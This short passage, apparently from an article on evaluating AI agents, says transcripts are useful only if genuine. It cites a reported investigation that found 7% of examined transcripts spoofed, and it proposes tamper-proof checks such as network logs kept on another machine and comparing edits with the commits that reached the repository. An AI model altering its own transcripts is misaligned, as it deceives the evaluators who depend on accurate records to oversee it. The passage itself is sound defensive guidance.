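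Transcripts are also useful only if they are genuine. METR spent six days at OpenAI for its August investigation and took no payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Evaluators therefore need records that the agent couldn't have altered, such as network logs kept on another machine. For code, they can compare the edits in the transcript with the commits that reached the repository.
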